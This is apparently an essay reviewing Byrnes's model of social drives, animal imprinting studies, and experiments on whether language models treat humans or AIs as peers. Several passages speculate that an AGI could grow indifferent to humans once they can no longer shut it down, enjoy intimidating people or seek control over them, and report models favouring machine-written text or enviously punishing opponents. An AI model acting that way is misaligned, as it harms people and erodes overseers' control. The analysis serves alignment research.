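A formula can summarize the circuit, though it is a simplification and not one that Byrnes gives:

R = c × a × f × p

Here R is the average reward the agent gets from an encounter, and c is the share of encounters in which the conspecific signal fires, from 0 to 1. Arousal is a, also from 0 to 1. The friend-or-enemy setting is f, from −1 for a bitter enemy to 1 for a close friend, and p is the pleasure the other seems to feel, from −1 for misery to 1 for delight. Because the terms multiply, R is zero if any of them is zero. If f and p are both negative, R is positive, as when someone enjoys an enemy's misery.

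### How approval leads to prestige and submission to dominance

Byrnes thinks the wish for admiration comes from the timing of the conspecific signal, even though nothing in the circuit represents the idea "she admires me". The signal fires strongly in a man when another person makes eye contact with him, turns to face him or walks up and says "hey". At those moments she is thinking about him, so if she seems pleased, she is probably pleased with him. After many such encounters, he learns to want people to feel good about him in particular. Approval Reward is thus the same mechanism as Sympathy Reward, operating when the other person's attention is on oneself, and it makes people seek prestige for its own sake.

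One reader asked how innate circuits, which don't process language, could detect that Zoe's "hey" was addressed to the listener. Byrnes replied that they don't need to. People have fixed triggers for attention, such as loud or nearby sounds, and Zoe has learned from experience how to set them off. People also learn to respond to their own names. By the same reasoning, an AI could learn what catches an AGI's attention and exploit it, even if nobody had designed the AGI to notice other AIs.

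Because the two rewards share a circuit, experience affects the balance between them. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly when someone looks at her or speaks to her. Her circuit is therefore active mostly when others are thinking about her, so she develops a strong wish for admiration and comparatively little compassion. Training could also shift the balance in an AGI. Byrnes notes that watching videos of people could teach it sympathy but not approval-seeking, because the people in them don't react to it. He doesn't say so, but an AGI that learned mainly from live conversations might, like Phoebe, care more about being admired than about how people were doing.

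The circuit also makes some people's admiration matter more than others'. Byrnes now thinks people want admiration from anyone with whom an interaction feels important, unless they see that person as an enemy. He used to think they wanted it from those they admire. On his current view, a moderately likeable boss's admiration can matter a great deal to her staff. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craves his parents' admiration but cared very little about that of a four-year-old who idolized him.

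The son's indifference suggests that an AGI with instincts like these could become indifferent to humans. While its builders could shut it down, it would have good reason to find its dealings with them important. If they lost that power, the arousal it had learned to feel around them would probably decline, and another AI capable of defeating it might arouse it much more than they would. But if its designers had also copied the innate triggers, a human's gaze would still arouse it somewhat. Whether that would be enough to matter depends on the relative strength of innate and learned arousal, which Byrnes does not estimate.

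Byrnes proposes that dominance-seeking comes from a separate circuit for the drive to feel feared, or to receive submission. Rats sometimes roll onto their backs when another rat threatens them, and an animal that others submit to gets first access to food and mates without a fight. In the proposed circuit, the brain detects that another member of its species seems afraid or submissive, scales the response by arousal and produces a reward. The effect is strongest when the frightened individual is looking at the one who frightened them.

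This is among the least developed parts of the theory. Byrnes noticed that the circuit might wrongly reward him for watching a friend submit to a bully who was threatening them both. He suggests fixing this by switching the circuit off whenever the person is also afraid. His description does not include the friend-or-enemy setting, so an agent with this drive could presumably enjoy seeing someone it liked be afraid.

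### Where rivals come from

Neither circuit contains a term for winning, and Byrnes doubts that people have a specific innate drive to lead. They can learn from experience that leading helps them get whatever they want, much as they learn not to play with loaded guns. He does think that the innate drives to feel liked or admired and to feel feared contribute to the desire to lead. An AGI that lacked both drives could still seek control over humans to achieve its other goals, but it would not want their deference for its own sake.

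Rivalry must then arise indirectly. Byrnes gives the example of two employees whose chief executive asks them both to suggest a restaurant. Each knows an excellent pizzeria and wants to be the one who answers, because the chief executive will be grateful to only one of them. Two AGIs that both sought approval from the same humans could likewise become rivals, even if neither cared what the other thought of it.

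Byrnes also thinks envy is a form of craving, not a social instinct. It is the frustration of being reminded of something one badly wants and cannot have. A boy without a juice box is frustrated when he sees Sally drinking juice, and he would also be frustrated if a shortage had left his lunch without its usual juice. Envy becomes social only because Sally causes his discomfort, which makes him more inclined to see her as an enemy. If Byrnes is right, an AGI could envy an agent that it did not recognize as one of its own kind at all. Another AI with more computing power might frustrate it the way the sight of juice frustrates the boy.

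This account fits awkwardly with evidence that envy depends on who the other person is. The reader who raised the Afghan survey also cited a 1988 paper by the psychologist Abraham Tesser and colleagues. They argued that when people are outperformed at a task they care about, the threat to their self-esteem is greater the closer they are to the person who did better. Frustration alone does not obviously explain this, since a stranger's success is just as much a reminder of what one lacks. Byrnes could answer that people think about their friends' successes more often, but his reply does not address this point.

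The same reader worried that Byrnes was adding parts to his model as problems came up. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact, and said he had little confidence in much of his reply, which he called early brainstorming. The reader proposed several experiments, such as measuring whether smiling and frowning muscles are active together when someone thinks about an admired rival. Byrnes doubted that the results would settle anything, because he could explain any outcome. This makes the theory hard to refute by studying behaviour, and stronger evidence would probably have to come from locating the neurons.

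### The same praise from a human and from an AI agent

Suppose an AGI with copied instincts has designed a bridge. Maria, a human engineer, reviews the design on a video call. An AI agent that communicates only by text also reviews it. Both approve it. Byrnes does not discuss such a case, and the numbers below are invented.

When Maria appears, her face and voice trigger the innate detectors, so the conspecific signal fires every time and c is 1. The AGI's attention shifts to her, and her smile activates its concept of pleasure, so p is 0.5. She has helped it before, so f is 0.8. She can reject the design but can do little else to the AGI, so a is 0.5. The average reward is 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. Because she is looking into the camera and talking about the AGI's work, this counts as Approval Reward, and the AGI learns to want her good opinion.

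The agent sends a message calling the design the best it has reviewed. The detectors have no face, voice or gait to respond to, so the signal depends entirely on what the AGI has learned. Suppose text from another AI triggers the signal one time in ten, making c 0.1. The agent has been helpful, so f is again 0.8, and the AGI associates praise with pleasure, so p is again 0.5. But the agent controls the budget for all the AGI's future projects, which raises a to 0.9. The average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.036, less than a fifth of what the AGI gets from Maria, although the agent has more power over it.

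If the AGI had worked with agents for years and its predictors had come to respond to them much as they do to people, c might be 0.8. The reward would then be 0.288, more than it gets from Maria's praise. With the other numbers unchanged, the agent's praise gives more reward than Maria's when c exceeds about 0.56. But if the AGI thought of the agent as a device without feelings, p would be zero, and the agent's praise would give no reward however often the signal fired.

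Fear works in much the same way. Suppose Maria objects to the design and then backs down nervously. Her voice and expression convey fear, and an AGI with the drive to feel feared would find this rewarding. If the text-only agent withdraws its objection because the AGI could delete it, the AGI has to infer fear from a line of text, and the reward signal may not fire at all. An AGI with detectors copied from humans would therefore get pleasure more reliably from intimidating Maria than from intimidating the agent.

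Copying human instincts literally would favour humans as peers, because their faces and voices would set off the signal without any learning. This advantage would shrink if the AGI dealt with humans mainly through text, forms and statistics, because its response to them would depend on learned predictors as much as its response to AIs. Byrnes warns that an AGI would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed, so the same drives might not produce the same behaviour.

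### The moral circle

Sympathy, like status, depends on the conspecific signal, so an AGI that misjudges who counts as a fellow being would also misjudge whose suffering matters. Byrnes calls avoiding such errors the problem of getting the right "moral circle". An AGI could wrongly exclude humans and be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. It could also include things without feelings, such as teddy bears, and spend resources on their welfare that could have gone to people.

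*Social drives 1* lists five ways someone can fail to receive an observer's sympathy. The observer may not think about her at all. He may think about her without seeing her as a person, for example by attending to a deformity instead of her face or by viewing her as an automaton. He may see her as an enemy, or as unimportant. Or he may believe she is doing well when she isn't.

People also have a motive to make these mistakes. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and they can stop the unpleasantness by looking away, or by deciding that she is unimportant or less than a person. Byrnes thinks compassion often survives partly because people take pride in being compassionate, an effect of Approval Reward. Anxiety can also force their attention back to a problem. An AGI that found human distress unpleasant could have the same motive to exclude humans from its peers, and if it did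 not care about anyone's approval, it would lack one of the restraints people have.

These kinds of exclusion would affect an AGI's status drives differently. If humans no longer triggered the conspecific signal, the AGI would lose its sympathy for them, but it would also stop wanting their admiration or enjoying their fear and defeats. If it merely found them unimportant, all these reactions would weaken. If it saw them as enemies, the signal would still fire, and their suffering would become rewarding. Designers could leave out spite, as Byrnes prefers, by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at a positive value. The AGIs would still want admiration, so they could still compete for prestige.

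Human instincts may already have mistaken a text-only AI for a peer. Byrnes's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help LaMDA, the company's chatbot, because he believed it was sentient. Byrnes considers this concern misplaced, though people who think chatbots may have feelings would disagree. Either way, text was enough to engage Lemoine's human instincts. Some animals make a similar mistake about humans and treat them as their own kind.

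Most people's social instincts respond to their families and not to bacteria, but the cases in between vary by person and culture. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes people who see bees as automatons until they read a blog post about them, or until people they admire start to care about bees. An AGI's social instincts might similarly come to include or exclude humans because those of the AIs it admired did. More speculatively, Byrnes discusses the Mesopotamians, who fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. He suggests that until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC, realistic images seemed alive to adults in the Near East and set off their social instincts, as they generally do not today. If so, people's responses changed because they learned to see images differently, while their innate detectors stayed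 the same.

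## What happens when the rival is of another kind?

Lemoine responded to a chatbot much as he would have responded to a person. Some animals that grow up among humans likewise treat humans as their own kind, and a few attack people as rivals. People now compete against machines that outperform them, both in games and at work. These cases are the nearest available evidence on how a superhuman AI might regard humans, although in most of the human cases people are responding to something stronger than themselves, while a superhuman AI would be responding to something weaker.

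### Imprinting

Newly hatched geese follow the first large moving thing they see, which is normally their mother. In the 1930s the zoologist Konrad Lorenz took her place, and the goslings followed him instead. Biologists call this rapid learning imprinting. It happens during a limited period early in life and determines what an animal treats as its parent or its own kind.

Imprinting can also affect whom an animal courts when it grows up. Male zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches tend to court Bengalese finches. *Comparison of reproductive behavior of farm animals* states that male livestock accept females of their own species as mates only if they have imprinted on them. This fits Byrnes's proposal that a crude innate detector for members of one's own species starts the learning and experience completes it.

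### Bulls that challenge people

Dairy bulls are notorious for attacking people, and beef bulls are less so. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist at Colorado State University, thinks the difference may come from how they grow up. Beef calves stay with their mothers, while people feed most dairy calves from buckets.

Edward Price and his colleagues at the University of California tested the idea on Herefords, a beef breed. The title of Price and Wallach's 1990 paper gives the main result: *Physical isolation of hand-reared Hereford bulls increases their aggressiveness toward humans*. According to Grandin, 75% of the bulls reared in individual pens threatened their handlers, and those reared in groups were less likely to attack. Only one of 1,000 bulls raised by their mothers attacked anybody. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the contrast, because a threat is much less serious than an attack.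 But all the bulls in the experiment were Herefords, so a difference between breeds cannot explain the result.

According to Grandin, a bull that grows up with cattle learns that he is a bull, while one that grows up alone with people may take them for his own kind. When he matures, he challenges them for dominance. The way he threatens people supports this explanation. According to the guide *Preventing Bull Accidents*, a bull about to attack stands sideways so that the other bull or the person can see how big he is. A person can sometimes make him back off by facing him squarely, which the guide describes as the human version of the same threat.

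Isolation might also make a bull aggressive even if he doesn't mistake people for bulls. In *Effects of group-rearing or partial isolation on later social behaviour of calves*, some calves spent eight months in separate pens, where they could see other calves but not mix with them, while others grew up in a group. When the researchers put them all together, almost every group-reared calf outranked every isolated one, and the isolated calves spent more time alone. A bull raised this way might threaten his handler because he never learned how to behave around others. However, calves from adjacent pens often kept each other company afterwards, so just seeing a neighbour seems to have influenced whom they later sought out.

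If Grandin is right, every bull has an urge to challenge other males, and the company he keeps when young determines whom he challenges. This is a counterexample to Hume's rule that we don't compare ourselves with those far above or below us. An adult bull can weigh ten times as much as his handler and would win a fight, yet he treats the handler as a competitor.

But the bull may not know how unequal the contest is. Grandin notes that most cattle never discover that they have grown strong enough to knock over a fence, because they learned to respect fences as calves. A superhuman AI would know how far ahead of humans it was. The bulls therefore show that a much stronger animal can see humans as rivals, but not whether it would still do so if it understood its advantage.

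### Llamas and the "berserk male"

Owners of llamas and alpacas tell a similar story about males that charge and bite people, though the evidence for it is weaker. The usual explanation is that young males imprint on people if they have too much human contact. The Merck Veterinary Manual warns that hand-raised young are likely to imprint on humans, show dominance or sexual behaviour toward them and become dangerous as they mature. *Malimprinting (Berserk-Male-Syndrome) in New World camelides* (Graf, 1993) describes how a young male's playful jumping up at a person turns into a fight between rivals when he is an adult. Graf puts the critical period between birth and about nine months, and advises keepers to raise young males in the herd with as little human contact as possible.

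The name "berserk male syndrome" came from a llama breeder, and few researchers have tested the explanation. Ball, Way and colleagues (2015), in *Survey-Based Examination of Demographics, Potential Causes and Treatments of Aberrant Behavior Syndrome*, surveyed owners and vets, 22 of whom had dealt with a case. Seventeen of the animals were intact males, four were castrated males and one was female. They became aggressive between one and three years of age, more often toward humans than toward other animals, and owners put down 15 of them. But mothers had raised most of the animals, and the aggression had no obvious link to how often people had handled them when young.

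This result is weaker evidence against the imprinting story than it seems, because the survey had no comparison group. Suppose people bottle-feed 2% of all llamas but 20% of those that become berserk. Most berserk llamas would then have grown up with their mothers, but bottle-fed llamas would still be more than ten times as likely as others to become berserk. We can't tell from the survey whether something like this is true or hand-rearing makes no difference.

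Ordinary affection does not seem to cause trouble in llamas and alpacas. Windschnurer, Eibl and colleagues (2020) observed 116 animals on 20 Austrian holdings for *Alpaca and llama behaviour during handling and its associations with caretaker attitudes*. On the 12 holdings that raised young, keepers who stroked the young more often in their first four weeks had more animals that were easy to lead, with a correlation of 0.64. None of the animals was a "berserker", so the study could not show what produces one. The researchers suspect long isolation from other llamas combined with intensive human contact, and cite the work on bulls in support.

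Both sets of findings suggest, though not conclusively, that the main cause is a lack of company of one's own kind. If copied instincts worked the same way, an AI that learned its social habits only from dealing with humans would be more likely to see them as rivals than one that also learned them among other AIs. This assumes that the AI has an early period when experience affects it strongly, as calves and crias (young llamas) do. It would have one only if its designers built it in or its training happened to produce one. The comparison also assumes a counterpart to the bull's instinct to fight other males, but Byrnes doubts that people have a specific drive to win.

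Even if an AI took humans for its own kind, the danger would depend on its other drives. Grandin writes that a dog's owner can become, in effect, the leader of its pack, which she considers harmless, while a bull may see its owner as a herdmate to challenge. Both animals include a human in their social world, but the bull's instincts make that dangerous.

### Unfair offers from people and computers

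Unlike the bulls, humans usually react less to a machine than they would to a person. The neuroscientist Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) showed this in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*. In the game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept even $1, but people often turn down such offers.

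Sanfey and colleagues scanned people's brains as they responded to offers they believed came from either other people or a computer. Participants rejected offers of $1 and $2 more often when the proposer was human. Unfair offers from humans also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region that other studies have linked to disgust and pain, than the same offers from a computer.

One explanation is that people feel slighted by an unfair offer only when it comes from a person. Another is that rejecting the offer punishes a person but not a computer. Both explanations depend on people believing that the computer has no feelings or intentions. A superhuman AI could hardly believe that of humans, since it would probably understand their intentions better than they do. People's calm about unfair offers from computers is therefore weak evidence that an AI would be calm about unfair offers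 from humans. An AI with instincts copied from humans might well take such an offer as an insult.

Caroline Zink and colleagues (2008) studied rank directly in *Know Your Place*. Participants played a simple game for money while seeing pictures and scores of a better player and a worse one, whom they believed to be playing in other rooms. The researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance, and the other players' scores did not affect anyone's winnings. Even so, seeing a superior human player activated part of the prefrontal cortex more than seeing an inferior one or a computer did. When players could move up or down the ranking, regions involved in emotion and in thinking about other people also became active.

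Since the others' scores had no effect on the money, the response seems to concern standing itself, and computers did not provoke it in the same way. But the participants compared themselves with both a better player and a worse one, and the better player had the stronger effect. An AI at the top of every ranking would have only worse players to compare itself with. If it responded as the participants did, it would attend less to humans than they did to it, though its attention would increase if its position seemed insecure.

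### Playing against language models

The computers in those experiments were simple, and people now think machines are capable of much more. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins £3. A player who expects the others to average 50 should guess lower, but the others may reason the same way and guess lower still. If everyone follows this reasoning to the end, they all choose zero.

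The students first played against one another, then against the language models ChatGPT and Claude. Their average guess fell from 29 against humans to 23 against the models, and the share who chose zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 who chose zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero, and four expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number and splitting the prize.

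The students misjudged the models, which were early versions by current standards. Both chose 50 and would have lost to any lower guess. The evidence for a change in behaviour is shaky, because the round against the models always came after those against humans, and practice alone may have lowered the guesses. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which the game against humans came first, the difference in averages was no longer statistically significant, although guesses of zero were still more common against the models.

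The experiment measured what people expect of an opponent, and those expectations can change without any feeling of rivalry. Similarly, a superhuman AI would have to predict what humans would do in order to deal with them, but it could do so without wanting to outrank them.

### Chess and Go

Chess and Go players have lived with superior machines for longer than any other group. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, four games to one. People still compete for titles in both games, and chess players and chess programs have separate rankings.

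The mathematics of chess ratings shows why separate rankings make sense. In the system named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the expected score of player A against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the difference between the ratings matters. Adding 100 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, so a rating has meaning only within a set of players who have played one another. Humans and engines, as chess programs are known, seldom meet in rated games, so a human's 2800 and an engine's 3500 are positions on two scales with no firm connection.

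If the scales did match, the human's expected score would be 1/(1 + 10^1.75), or less than 2%. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the engine won, it would score 1 against an expected 0.98, so its rating would hardly change. The engine and the human would learn equally little from that result, as Festinger's theory would suggest.

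Human players have learned from machines that can beat them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed millions of moves that professional Go players made over seven decades. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before. A chess engine threatens a player's standing mainly when a human opponent secretly consults it, because the engine then affects the human ranking.

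Lee took his defeat differently. When he retired in November 2019, aged 36, he told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had other reasons to leave, including a long dispute with the Korean professional association. He played his farewell match against a program. Ke Jie, the Chinese champion, lost all three of his games to AlphaGo in 2017 but kept competing.

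Lee's explanation suggests that he had wanted to be the best at Go, and that being the best human was not enough. Most professionals had always known that somebody was better than they were, so they lost less when a machine became the best player. This interpretation rests on one man's remarks, but it fits the evidence that rank matters most near first place. Lee's case also shows that people can be hurt by comparison with a rival of another kind, even when separate rankings are available.

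A superhuman AI comparing itself with humans would be in AlphaGo's position, because it would not lose its top rank to them. Its position would be more like Lee Sedol's if a newer AI overtook it. If it wanted to be the best at something, and not just the best of its generation, it could find its successor as discouraging as Lee found AlphaGo.

### Losing to a machine at work

A professional player can ignore machines and still earn a living, because audiences pay to watch humans. Most workers lack that protection. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (2019), Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people preferred workers in general to be replaced by other humans rather than by robots. When people imagined losing their own job, their preference shifted toward robots, because being replaced by a machine threatened their self-worth less.

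The result fits Goethals and Darley's view that people compare themselves with others who resemble them in relevant ways. Being replaced by another person is evidence that one was not good enough, but a robot is too different for the comparison to mean as much. However, the participants were mostly judging imagined situations, and a robot on an assembly line is easier to dismiss as a rival than an AI that writes better reports than its human colleague.

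Working alongside AI can affect people even when they do not see it as a competitor. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), participants did one task with an AI's help and then a different one alone. The help improved their work on the first task, but afterwards they reported less interest and more boredom than people who had worked alone throughout. Working alone may have seemed dull after working with help, in which case they were comparing it with their earlier experience rather than comparing themselves with the AI.

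Granulo and colleagues' finding is hard to apply in reverse, to an AI comparing itself with humans. The people in the study had lost, so they had a reason to console themselves that the robot was a different sort of thing. An AI that outperformed humans would have no loss to excuse, and so would lack this motive for putting them in a separate class. The motive might arise if humans beat the AI at something it cared about. An AI with human-like pride could then decide that humans were too different to count, or, like Lee, find that the difference did not help.

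## Whom do present AI systems treat as their peers?

Lee Sedol could explain what losing to AlphaGo meant to him. A language model can also write fluently about being outdone, but its words are weaker evidence of whom it ranks itself against, because developers train it first to predict text written mostly by humans and then to act as a helpful assistant. They do not give it a reward function copied from the human drives to be admired or feared. Human raters' approval helps to shape many models, but as far as anyone knows, nothing in those models corresponds to Byrnes's conspecific signal.

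Imitation alone can produce behaviour that looks social. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) gave 77 language models openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models, which have had only the first stage of training, wrote sentences that favoured the "we" and disparaged outsiders. In human writing, "we" usually means a group of people, so the models had probably learned a human habit along with a human point of view. Present models can therefore give only indirect evidence about an AI with copied instincts.

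A model might behave differently toward humans and AIs for at least three reasons. It might expect one group to be more capable and adjust its behaviour accordingly. It might favour its own kind. Or it might care about its standing, and mind being outdone by one group more than by the other. Only the third reason would make it a status-seeker, and most of the experiments could not have detected that motive.

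### Guesses against humans and AIs

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) used the guessing game that students had played against ChatGPT and Claude, in which the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A low guess implies that the player expects the others to reason through many steps.

Kim tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompts described each model's opponents as humans, as other AI models, or as "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for 4,200 trials in total.

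Twenty-one of the models guessed significantly lower against AIs than against humans, typically 0 rather than 20. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, dropped straight to 0 against AIs. The other nine dropped in steps. Claude Opus 4, for example, had a median guess of 19 against humans, 8.25 against other AIs and 3.25 against AIs like itself. The remaining seven models, mostly older or smaller, showed no clear difference or an odd one. GPT-3.5 had a median guess of 50 against every opponent. Kim calls this ability to distinguish opponents self-awareness, and concludes that the 21 models rank themselves above other AIs and other AIs above humans.

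The gap between models' guesses against humans and against AIs is large, averaging 15.6 points. The evidence that models rank themselves above other AIs is much weaker. That gap averages 1.15 points, though Kim acknowledges that the twelve models that already guessed zero could not go lower. Kim also counted a model as self-aware only if its guesses fell in the expected order, which excluded two Gemini models that guessed higher against AIs like themselves. Including all 28 models shrinks the average gap to about 0.45 points. Most of the drop comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose median guess was 3 against other AIs and 15 against AIs like itself.

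The wording of the prompts may also have affected the guesses. Kim prints the prompts with the phrase "other AI models" but elsewhere describes them as referring to "advanced" AI models, and the word "advanced" would have given a model reason to expect stronger opponents. Kim also warns that the phrase "like you" and the instruction to think step by step could have influenced the guesses.

A belief about ability explains nearly all of these results, and it is roughly correct. The students averaged 29 when they played one another, so the winning number was about 19, and the models' guess of 20 against humans was close. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games, reports that the models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical solution, which is zero in the students' game. Teo (2026)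 reports in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that recent studies find more capable models play closer to the theoretical solution and less like people.

However, the models somewhat overestimated other AIs. If the 28 models had played one another and each had given its median guess, the average would have been about 8 and the winning number about 5. The twelve that guessed zero would have lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose median was 5.

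The game gives a model the same reason to win against any opponent, so its guesses don't reveal whether it would mind losing to an AI more than to a human. The guesses are still relevant to a future AI that seeks status. If its copied instincts led it to compare itself with others the way Festinger thought humans do, and it shared these models' view of who reasons well, it would tend to compare itself with other AIs.

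### A shared taste for machine-written text

Two models that think equally well of an opponent can still favour their own kind. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested for this favouritism by adapting a method economists use to detect discrimination by employers. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 consumer products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write descriptions of the same items. The same five models then acted as buyers or reviewers, choosing between a human's description and a model's without being told who had written which.

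The models mostly chose items that a model had described. To check whether those descriptions were simply better, the researchers also asked 13 human assistants to choose, with six judging each type of item. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the machine-written description.

| Item | Text by GPT-4: models' choices | Text by GPT-4: humans' choices | Text by GPT-3.5: models' choices | Text by GPT-3.5: humans' choices |
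|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89 | 36 | 66 | 29 |
| Papers | 78 | 61 | 60 | 49 |
| Films | 70 | 58 | 56 | 57 |

Laurito and colleagues interpret the gap between models and humans as a bias against humans as a class. They suggest that machine-written prose may have a halo effect, leading a model to judge whatever the prose describes more favorably. They worry that people who cannot afford a good AI writing assistant will lose out, and that AI agents may eventually do business mainly with one another.

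But the models may have been responding to style, regardless of who wrote the text. Yu (2025) makes this point in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal that published the study, and adds that some of the human descriptions may have been less polished. Six human judges per type of item are too few to rule that out. Laurito and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the models reacted against signs of a human writer's race, class or nationality, which machine prose lacks. In that case, the models would have absorbed a human prejudice about other humans.

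*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found no clear evidence that models prefer their own text to that of other models. In 21,828 choices from the original experiments, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, given how popular that text was with all the models and how much each model liked machine prose in general. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the true difference could be zero. The test would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. By comparison, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than the human assistants did.

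Familiarity plausibly explains the shared taste. Żatuchin cites research in which language model judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, regardless of who wrote it. Models from different companies learn from much the same material, so they would presumably find each other's prose predictable.

Other studies have found models that favour their own text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examined language models that screen job applications. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, an announcement by the trustworthy-AI research institute TRAILS, reports that such models may favour résumés written by the same model over those written by humans or competing models. Żatuchin also reanalysed a 2024 experiment in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a database and one written by a model.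 The models favoured their own passages by about 15 points. But a model's own passage repeats what the model would already answer, so the models may have favoured these passages for their content rather than their authorship. Whether models favour their own text probably depends on the task.

None of these results requires the judge to care about rank, since a model that recommends a product isn't competing with whoever described it. They also don't show that models favour AIs themselves, because a person who had a chatbot write their advertisement would presumably get the same advantage. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models favour one kind over another, because its experiments vary whether the agent's counterpart appears to be human. It describes the resulting bias as dependent on what the agent believes about its counterpart. If that holds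 up, a false label could change how an agent treats someone.

### Playing against oneself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used labels to find out whether a model cooperates more with itself than with an unnamed AI. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally. A player who contributed c points when the two together contributed T therefore earned

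10 − c + 0.8T

in that round. If one player put in 8 points and the other 2, the first earned 10 points and the second earned 16. Each point a player contributes costs her 0.2 points after her share comes back and gives the other player 0.8, so it also moves her a full point behind. A player who cared only about beating the other would contribute nothing.

Long and Teplica had GPT-4o play against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick against Qwen3. They told each model to pursue the common good, to pursue its own payoff, or simply to follow the rules. In some games they described the opponent as "another AI agent". In others they falsely gave the opponent the model's own name, so GPT-4o, for instance, read that it was playing GPT-4o. They ran 100 games for each combination.

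Telling models they were playing themselves changed their contributions by up to four points out of ten, but not in a consistent direction. In the first study, it mostly raised contributions from models with the selfish instruction and lowered them from models with the cooperative instruction. Llama 4 followed no clear pattern. The researchers then ran a second study with reworded prompts, in which they stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked the models to explain their choices. Most of the differences shrank, and some reversed. For example, when a selfish Sonnet 4 faced a cooperative GPT-4o, being told it was playing itself raised Sonnet's contribution by 3.85 points in the first study and lowered it by 0.32 in the second.

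In a third study, each model actually played against three copies of itself. With the cooperative instruction, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when the prompt named its opponents, whereas it had contributed slightly less in the two-player games. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference.

The results don't show a steady preference for one's own kind, which should have raised contributions throughout, or a steady rivalry with one's copies, which should have lowered them. Long and Teplica are unsure of the cause but suspect that it has to do with what the models expect of a similar mind, since the models' explanations occasionally mentioned that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities. Such an expectation could raise or lower contributions. A selfish player might cooperate because it expected its double to reach the same conclusion, while a generous one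 might hold back because it suspected its double of planning to cheat.

The prompts may account for some of the effect. In the first study, Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on the repeated reminders, and in one game it counted seven and took them as emphasizing competition. The experiment also had no human opponents, so it can't show whether the models would have treated a human better or worse than another AI. Long and Teplica suggest testing this next.

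### Tests of envy

The clearest sign that a model cares about its status would be that it gives up something it wants to stop another from getting ahead. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for this by having each choose how to divide points between itself and another named model. One of the three sets of options is shown below.

| Option | Own points | Other model's points | Lead over the other |
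|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 |

A model maximizing only its own points would choose A, even though the other player would then finish ahead. A model trying only to finish ahead would choose D, which would lose it one point and the other player six. The researchers made up the other player's moves. After its first choice, the model learned whether it was ahead or behind and could change its choice. It then saw the other player's choice and could change again. The researchers ran 896 conversations for each set of options.

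The models behaved differently. Llama 4 Maverick moved from moderate choices to ones that punished the other model, even though this lowered its own score. After an opponent made an aggressive move, one of the Qwen models gave up four points to reduce that opponent's score. Mistral Small 3.2 kept cooperating even when it fell behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose option B throughout, and in one explanation it cited both the gain for each side and its own modest advantage. This choice tells us little about its motive, because B suits a model that wants a fair amount for everyone as well as one that wants to stay ahead.

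Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe one of the study's scores as measuring how far a model puts its own points first, but their formula gives zero to a model that takes the most points it can and one to a model that takes the fewest. Llama's high score, which they call self-interest, therefore means that it gave up points. That is more consistent with their claim that Llama acted enviously than with their label.

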